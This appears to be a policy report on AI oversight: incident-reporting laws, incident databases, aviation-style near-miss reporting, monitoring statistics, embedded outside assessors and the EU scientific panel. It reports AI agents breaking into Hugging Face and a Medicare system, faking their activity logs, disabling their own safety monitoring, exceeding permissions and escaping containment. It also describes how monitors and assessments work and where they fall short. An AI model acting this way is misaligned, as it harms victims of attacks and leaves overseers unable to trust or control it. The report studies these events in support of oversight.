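Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nothing published by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception or a real attack. The hardest condition to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was far short of mass death or huge losses.

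Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". But OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation came out 16 days later, and the investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That evidence makes the deception condition look much easier to meet. Whether the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe remains debatable, though agents that conceal their actions and attack a company together seem quite relevant to the risk of a far more damaging cyberattack.

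The EU's code is clearer because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and the breach was probably reportable under it. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public sale by the time of the break-in, and the code also covers versions of a model with fewer safeguards. If only the unreleased prototype had been involved, it would have been less clear whether the breach was reportable.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack. Counting from then, the code's five-day deadline was 25 July. If the American definition had covered the breach, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's would have been 23 July if its law had also been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all of these deadlines.

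A deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in mid-August and reported to Australia on 10 September. If the victim had been a European agency and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day deadline would have fallen around 20 August, three weeks earlier.

No reporting deadline would have shortened the more than ten weeks between the first attempt in May and OpenAI's recognition of the problem. New York's 72-hour deadline would produce a report at most 12 days sooner than California's 15-day deadline, and both periods start only once the developer knows enough. New York's period also starts when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by not reaching a conclusion.

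The American laws also do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, however capable they are. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for a report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### Collections made from news reports

Outsiders have kept their own lists of AI incidents for years. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a link to a public account of harm or near-harm involving AI. Editors decide whether each submission qualifies and group articles about the same event under one numbered incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

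The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the news, label each story as an incident or a hazard, and write the summary. This approach collects far more entries, needs few editors and can be very quick, as it was with the Hugging Face breach. But it can create an entry from a story that isn't mainly about an incident or hazard. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is about a company reorganisation and mentions the Hugging Face breach only as background. The software's reasons for including the story cite the dangers of advanced models.

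Counts from such lists depend on what journalists cover. If newspapers covered 5% of incidents one year and 8% the next, the count would rise by 60% even if AI caused as much harm as before. Journalists write several stories about one event at a famous company but may write none about a faulty benefits system in a small town. Neither collection could have listed the Medicare breach when it happened in June, because no journalist knew about it until September.

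These lists are still useful for finding examples. A committee that wants to know how chatbots have misled patients can read a dozen cases in an afternoon. It should not use the yearly totals to decide whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

### The 19 cases OpenAI published

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began publishing accounts of its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. An incident from those months that was first disclosed on 16 October was between 108 and 168 days old. In the last 108 days alone, OpenAI had released new models on four separate days, including GPT-6 Astra. Anyone advising on those releases from public information would not have known about the incident.

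Some of the delay came from late discovery, since OpenAI had to search old records. OpenAI also had to decide what to tell the public and when, and outsiders sometimes reported incidents first. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

OpenAI published faster at least once. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

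OpenAI deserves credit for this, because SB 53 had not required it to disclose the Hugging Face breach. However, a company that chooses its own cases can leave out the most embarrassing ones. The total of 19 is also not a rate, and it could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' or that OpenAI searched harder.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions doctors and others had reported with the number that closer surveillance found or predicted. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions, the median was lower in some of the general practice studies, at 80%, but still about 95% in the hospital studies.

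Under-reporting delays the discovery of a pattern. If an agency needs five similar reports before it investigates and 6% of cases are reported, about 83 people will have been harmed by the time it investigates. If 20% are reported, the number falls to 25.

No comparable estimate of underreporting exists for AI, and the medical figure may be a poor guide. Doctors often cannot tell whether a drug or an illness caused a symptom. A company that discovers its agent has accessed someone else's computer knows the cause, although it may have other reasons not to report the incident. Harm from long conversations with a chatbot is closer to the medical case because its cause is also hard to establish, and the unreported share could well be as high.

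Researchers could estimate the missing cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list, made from news reports, has 200 incidents, another, made from company records, has 100, and ten incidents appear on both. The news list then contains a tenth of the incidents in the company records. If it also contains a tenth of all incidents, the total is about 2,000:

200 × 100 / 10 = 2,000

Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would underestimate the total number of incidents, because both draw on the news and would overlap too much. An accurate estimate requires company records, which outsiders do not have.

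When anyone can download a model, even its developer may have no records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, its victims would probably notice before the model's developer did. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. In such cases, a reporting form that victims can find and understand would be more useful than a shorter deadline for developers.

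### How aviation hears about near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

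The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Experienced aviation staff read it and may call the reporter with questions. NASA removes the name and other identifying details and sends the reporter proof of filing. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it. It also puts some of the anonymised reports in a public database.

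Reporters get limited immunity in return. If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will normally impose no fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have been found in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The FAA gives up some punishments for honest mistakes to get information it would otherwise seldom receive.

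The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. They can show that a problem exists and how it came about, which is often sufficient to fix a confusing sign.

### Sharing near misses in AI

Reporting near misses is the best answer to the objection that reporting comes only after harm. A company and its competitors can learn almost as much from an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment as from one that succeeds. None of the four sets of rules requires separate reports of ordinary near misses. The EU's code calls for data on a near miss only when a company can reasonably connect it to a serious incident.

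New York came close to requiring more. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the state's earlier bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for its sponsor said these could include events that had not yet led to harm. The definition in the final law matches California's instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law aligned some key definitions with California's but kept the much shorter deadline. The wider definition would probably have done more to prevent harm than the 12 days gained by the shorter deadline.

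OpenAI now wants a stronger AI law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. Most reports could be periodic and cover many events, while the few urgent ones would need only a short notice at first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors, lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a priority.

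NASA's role would be harder to copy than its form. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a pilot's name from a report hides their identity well. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report about a new coding agent. A neutral recipient could wait until two companies had described similar events and then publish a joint account, but this would delay the warning. In urgent cases, the recipient could privately tell the other developers what to check without saying who had found the problem.

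### Too many reports, and the risk of filing one

Lower thresholds would bring in more reports, many of them trivial. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users filed a report each week, there would be 10,000 reports a week. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 42 people working full-time. Software can group duplicates and pick out the most serious reports, as long as people regularly check a sample of what it sets aside. An agency without the budget for this should start with reports from companies and professionals, such as doctors and teachers, who are likely to send fewer and better ones. An expert committee could help choose the categories and review difficult cases, but it should not read every report.

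Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. The EU's code states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is doubtful whether this will hold in practice, though it notes that Europe's data breach rules take the same approach. New York exempts reports from public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but a victim's lawyers can still seek the company's own records in court.

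Companies have reason to fear that disclosing an incident will bring scrutiny. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded documents. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary disclosure, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that say little. A legal duty to report reduces this disadvantage because rivals have to report as well. But if the duty applies only to what a company's own assessments uncover, the company could avoid reporting by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for the assessments to prevent this.

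Limited immunity could work for AI companies if it were as narrow as aviation's. A regulator could waive its own fines for an inadvertent near miss that a company reported within ten days, unless the company had hidden evidence or recently had a similar failure. People who were harmed could still sue. Staff would need separate protection, because the engineer who first sees AI agents passing notes to each other may have more to fear from a manager than from a regulator.

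## Continuous monitoring and resident outside assessors

Companies can notice and report incidents sooner if they monitor their AI systems' activity around the clock. They can also bring in resident outside assessors to look for what staff have missed. Both could give a committee new evidence between meetings, but the company controls most of that evidence.

### How monitoring works

No staff could read a billion conversations a week, so companies monitor in stages. Software checks a random sample of activity, or all of it, and flags whatever resembles a known problem. The activity may be customers' conversations or the work of agents inside the company, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Staff read the flagged cases, dismiss most of them and pass the serious ones to someone who can restrict an account, stop an agent or withdraw an update.

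A random sample has to be large to catch a rare fault. If the fault appears in a share *p* of cases, the chance of missing it in *n* cases, roughly e^(−*pn*), falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once therefore takes about this many cases:

*n* = 3/*p*

A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000 conversations, which a service with a billion conversations a week handles in about three minutes. A panel of experts who read 500 transcripts would have a 0.5% chance of seeing it.

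Experts can make the sample much smaller if they know where to look. In the invented example of the chatbot that recommended excessive doses of a children's painkiller, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is with a Portuguese-speaking parent asking about medicines, and the chatbot gets one in 100 of those wrong. The fault still appears in only one conversation in 100,000. But someone who sampled only these parents' conversations would need 300 of them, which a paediatrician could read in two days. A council of doctors that met quarterly could draw up a list of such groups, and the company could sample each group every day.

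### False alarms

Screening every conversation avoids the sampling problem, but when harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false. Suppose a million conversations include ten harmful ones, and the software catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag nine harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

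A company can put the flagged conversations through a slower, more careful check before anyone reads them. The table assumes this check keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag.

| | Flags per million conversations | Harmful ones among them | Share that are real | Full-time reviewers for a billion conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
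| First screen only | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | About 2,100 |
| First screen and second check | 18 | 8 | 45% | About 38 |

The second check misses about one more harmful conversation per million but makes the work manageable. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the table assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the company trained both on similar examples, the second would often repeat the first's mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's murder scene.

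More common problems are much easier to screen for. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated, the first screen in the example would flag 1,350 of them in every million users and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so more than half of the flags would be correct.

The raw number of flags can also hide an increase in harmful conversations. If an update doubled them from 10 to 20 per million, the first screen would produce nine more flags on top of 1,009, but chance alone often moves the total by about 30. To detect the increase, the company would have to count the cases that reviewers had confirmed.

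### What developers report about their monitors

Some of the screens that need the least computing power are activation probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it processes text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, describes probes as practical and deployed in safety systems at leading developers. Anthropic's probes check both the user's message and the model's answer for signs of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes check only the user's message, for signs of hacking. Both look for people misusing a model, not for a model acting against its developer.

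Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. These translations could help a reviewer decide quickly whether a flagged problem is real, but an inaccurate one could lead the reviewer to dismiss a real problem.

METR, an outside evaluation organisation, tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI in two three-week exercises in 2026 and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

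Such tests can easily sound broader than they were. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and revised it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A committee that heard only that outsiders had tested the monitoring would have overestimated what the tests covered.

Companies also choose what to publish about their monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's August 2026 report because it disclosed a lot that the company did not have to, some of it alarming. But his favourable view depended on presuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

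### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Resident assessors can check some of what a company chooses to publish. METR had already done something similar at several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model.

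METR's work at Anthropic went deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. At 40 hours a week, the staff time comes to about 1,100 hours, 17 times what the eight-member council in the earlier example spends in meetings in a year. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

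The assessors wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Their central estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate for growth in test scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the data.

When METR included other developers' models, its figure was 1.4 times. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

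Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact private information, redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether every redaction was necessary.

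METR kept the right to state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

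The redactions matter more here than they would for a simple measurement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts might have interpreted it differently, but the public report contains too little information for them to interpret it themselves.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they disagreed with the company about its own early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that these models had already crossed it. A council that relied on company briefings would probably not have known enough to raise this.

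METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, and Anthropic released five models in between. Resident assessors may see evidence early, but the public and any committee that depends on public reports can still wait months for their conclusions. Whether the assessors help sooner depends on what they tell the company during their stay.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that METR's assessment, though partly redacted, had raised concern among AI researchers about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and that some had called for new regulation.

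### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has long let outsiders test its models, but on narrower terms. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it gave testers the models it meant to release by default, and deeper access where a test needed it. It offered to pay all testers, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and the company checked their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

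Testing of this kind often comes too late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo, a safety laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider who sees only the model cannot check those procedures.

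In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
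| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including what its monitors may have missed | Versions of the model saved during training, samples of what it did, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one kept inside the company, and transcripts of earlier runs |
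| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analysing models' internal activity |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR may set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed that METR will test the company's monitors again.

The assessments vary in size. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 4,000 hours of work. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, planned to start its six-week assessment in early December and hopes to return for a fuller one in early 2027.

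Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

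These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but they could discourage the most useful conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of assessment existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions are still a weakness. Before the Hugging Face breach, three groups of OpenAI staff each saw part of the problem and apparently never combined what they knew. Assessors who could read everyone's messages would have been more likely to put the parts together than assessors who could see only selected records.

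The assessors have more freedom to publish than OpenAI's earlier testers had. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions. Goodfire will publish some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

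A much more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was such a model. If Transluce tested a similar one, it could not tell the public what it found.

It could, however, tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and can bring it disputes about access or redactions after trying its contact at OpenAI and then the company's executives. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can halt a release and would otherwise depend heavily on the company's staff to tell it when that might be necessary. Its members sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so they are not fully outsiders, but they have more power over the company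 than any of the assessors.

OpenAI also expects time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). This is sensible for a security weakness, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. But if a fault is already hurting users, a long delay would leave them unaware of it.

The assessors have their own interests. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and workspace. The company's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire is the most awkward case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still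 make models safer, but it is weak evidence of outside oversight.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems a fair assessment. OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them access that outsiders have rarely had. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the programme began, warned that such assessments might achieve little if the findings had little influence on decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell yet how much influence they will have.

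### Previews for the government

In 2026, limited previews also let the US government test some models before companies released them widely. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit group does not have. OpenAI said in 2025 that it worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

The length of a preview limits what testers can do. During the two-week GPT-5.6 preview, ten government testers with access from the first day could have spent about 800 hours on the model. That might be enough to look for dangerous abilities, but not to examine how OpenAI had trained the model or used it internally. Independent testers work to similar schedules. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the general release, but its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on release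 day.

A preview also does not show the government what the company changes afterwards, and an advisory council learns the test results only if somebody shares them. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer harshly criticized the whole arrangement in the title of its article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### Turning expert judgement into a test

Experts can also write grading criteria that software can apply to every new release. For each test conversation, they describe what a good or dangerous answer would contain, and the software grades each model's answer against that description. The experts do most of their work once, and companies can then run the test as often as they like.

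OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a mental health benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. That is ten times as many people as OpenAI's well-being council had when it began. OpenAI noted that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers more ordinary conversations, such as those about a difficult relationship or everyday stress.

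A test like this suits products that change often. Bringing 80 clinicians together for each of the eight updates to ChatGPT's chat model between February and October 2026 would have been impractical, but software could have run their test every time. Because the test is open, people outside OpenAI can run it too, including on competitors' models and after unannounced changes.

Three weeks before OpenAI published its test, Transluce released a larger independent evaluation of how models respond to people in crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from American and Chinese developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 kinds of behaviour to look for, and software judged each conversation.

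The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for some older ones, including GPT-4o. The newest models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, but they would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user might be writing about themselves.

The researchers identified that last problem only during the evaluation. Half of the 14 behaviours were well understood clinically, while the rest were less clear-cut and emerged during the work. Experts who write a test therefore have to revise it when they see how models answer, and a company that keeps using the original version will miss what they have learned since.

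These tests measure common tendencies well but rare faults badly. Transluce's 50,000 conversations come to about 650 for each model version, which gives less than a 1% chance of seeing a fault that appears at random in one conversation in 100,000. Even if a version behaved perfectly in all 650, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as one in 217 (650 divided by three). Transluce deliberately included difficult users, which makes failures more likely to appear, so its percentages do not show how often real users encounter them.

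Test conditions may also differ from real use. Most outside testers reach models through the API, which developers use to build products, while most people use an app with its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the two for current models. It could not do the same for older models because they were no longer available in the apps.

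Simulated conversations cannot capture some harms, such as a user becoming dependent over months in which every answer looks acceptable. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Developers can end up training their models to do well on a particular test, especially a public one, without making them safer in conversations the test does not include.

A test also cannot cover a problem that its designers have not thought of, such as flattery before the GPT-4o update. But once experts write a test for a new concern, the company can run it on every later update.

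### Privacy, consent and cost

Monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. With the first screen in the example, staff would read about 1,000 harmless conversations, some of them about illness, sex or suicidal thoughts, for every nine harmful ones. The second check would cut the harmless ones to about ten. Better screening therefore protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time.

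Outsiders can often learn enough without reading anyone's conversations. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with chatbots to make its simulated users more realistic, and published a privacy-preserving dataset based on that information. But finding the few users harmed by a particular update requires looking at real conversations.

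Both monitoring and resident assessors also depend largely on the developer's consent. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they do with it. When a company runs the model itself, it can see much more but may choose not to look or let others look. METR and the four assessors at OpenAI have access by agreement, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to invite the assessors back, so those who expect to return have some reason to avoid upsetting it. Publishing the requests a company refused makes this pressure easier to notice, but a legal right of access would protect assessors better.

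Assessors are also far more expensive than a committee. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about 370 times the yearly cost of the US Food and Drug Administration's digital health committee. The comparison is rough, because METR will spend the money on many projects, perhaps over several years. A company that trains the most advanced models can afford a few resident assessors. A small firm that builds a therapy app on someone else's model could hardly afford them, though it could run an open test such as MentalHealthBench.

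Often nobody outside the company judges whether its staff handled the flags well. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a harmful conversation, it is recorded as a false alarm. A part-time panel could help by checking a sample of the dismissed cases. In the example, about eight harmful and ten harmless conversations per million remain flagged after both checks. If the staff dismiss all ten harmless ones and wrongly dismiss two of the harmful ones, one in six dismissals is a mistake. A panel that read 20 dismissed cases, drawn at random from many millions of conversations, would have a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake, and could do it in an afternoon. The company would have to keep the dismissed cases and let the panel choose which ones to read.

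## Expert panels that can be called at short notice

Most committees that advise on AI meet on dates fixed before anyone knows what they will need to discuss. Committees can also meet in response to a problem. In 2021, the US vaccine committee met the day after officials recommended pausing a vaccine because of reports of rare blood clots. The European Union now has a panel of AI experts whose members can issue alerts themselves.

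### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission began looking for members on 16 June 2025, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, 350 days later and two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

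The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, they cover fields such as cyberattacks, misuse and the evaluation of models, so this panel is more specialised than the UN's. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, co-wrote the outside investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, whereas critics of the UN panel looked for its members' declarations and could not find them.

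The panel can formally raise an alarm under the Act by issuing a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90*, an annotated copy of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for one. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meet those conditions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and the classification brings extra duties such as incident reporting. Neither ground requires proof of harm, so the panel can act on early evidence.

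### From a suspicion to an order

The table shows the steps from one member's suspicion to an order against a company, assuming a full panel of 60. The panel's steps come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and the later ones come from the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
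|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | Any member | None |
| Ask for a company's documents | The member leading the task, with the backing of 20 members; then the AI Office | Two weeks for the AI Office, then a deadline for the company |
| Issue the alert | 31 members | None |
| Act on the alert or close it | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Evaluate the model | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | The company's deadline for giving access varies by case |
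| Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | None |

Acting on an alert can take longer than the two-week limit, because the limit starts only once the alert is complete, and the AI Office can make an alert incomplete again by asking for more information. If it asks on day 13 and the panel takes a week to answer, the two weeks start again on day 20, and the decision can come as late as day 34.

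The AI Board's meeting schedule could also delay the evaluation step. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, before an evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and would likely meet next in early March. If the Office waited for that meeting, an alert issued on 19 November would not lead to an evaluation for more than three months. Article 92 does not require a meeting, however, so consulting the Board by email might be enough.

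The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. But it must first find that, on initial evidence, the provider has broken the Act, so it would be harder to use these measures against a company that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

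The European Commission says its AI Office will start with technical discussions with companies, and that formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, are for when discussion is not enough.

### The panel's first six months

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to 23 November, does not mention one. The panel could have issued one without it being made public, because the rules do not list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish.

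On 9 October the panel held a special meeting outside its schedule with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about AI systems escaping human control. The meeting came 80 days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel was new, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But even counting from 2 August, the panel took 68 days to hold the special meeting, so the power to meet at short notice did not lead to a quick meeting.

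After the meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. None of this needed an alert, because the Office already knew about the incidents from the news. An alert would be far more useful for a problem that only a few specialists had noticed.

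It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not, the panel could warn the AI Office about such a model, but the Office might have no power to respond. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners urge EU leaders to follow up the questions with powers the Office clearly has, namely evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

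### Unscheduled reports at the United Nations

In a 2025 proposal for the UN panel, written for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Morse and colleagues suggest that four working groups write the unscheduled reports. Each group would have 15 to 20 specialists and meet every two weeks. Governments and the panel's main committee could suggest urgent topics, but the working group's chair would decide. The group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as its own members agreed, and finalise the report after consulting the main committee.

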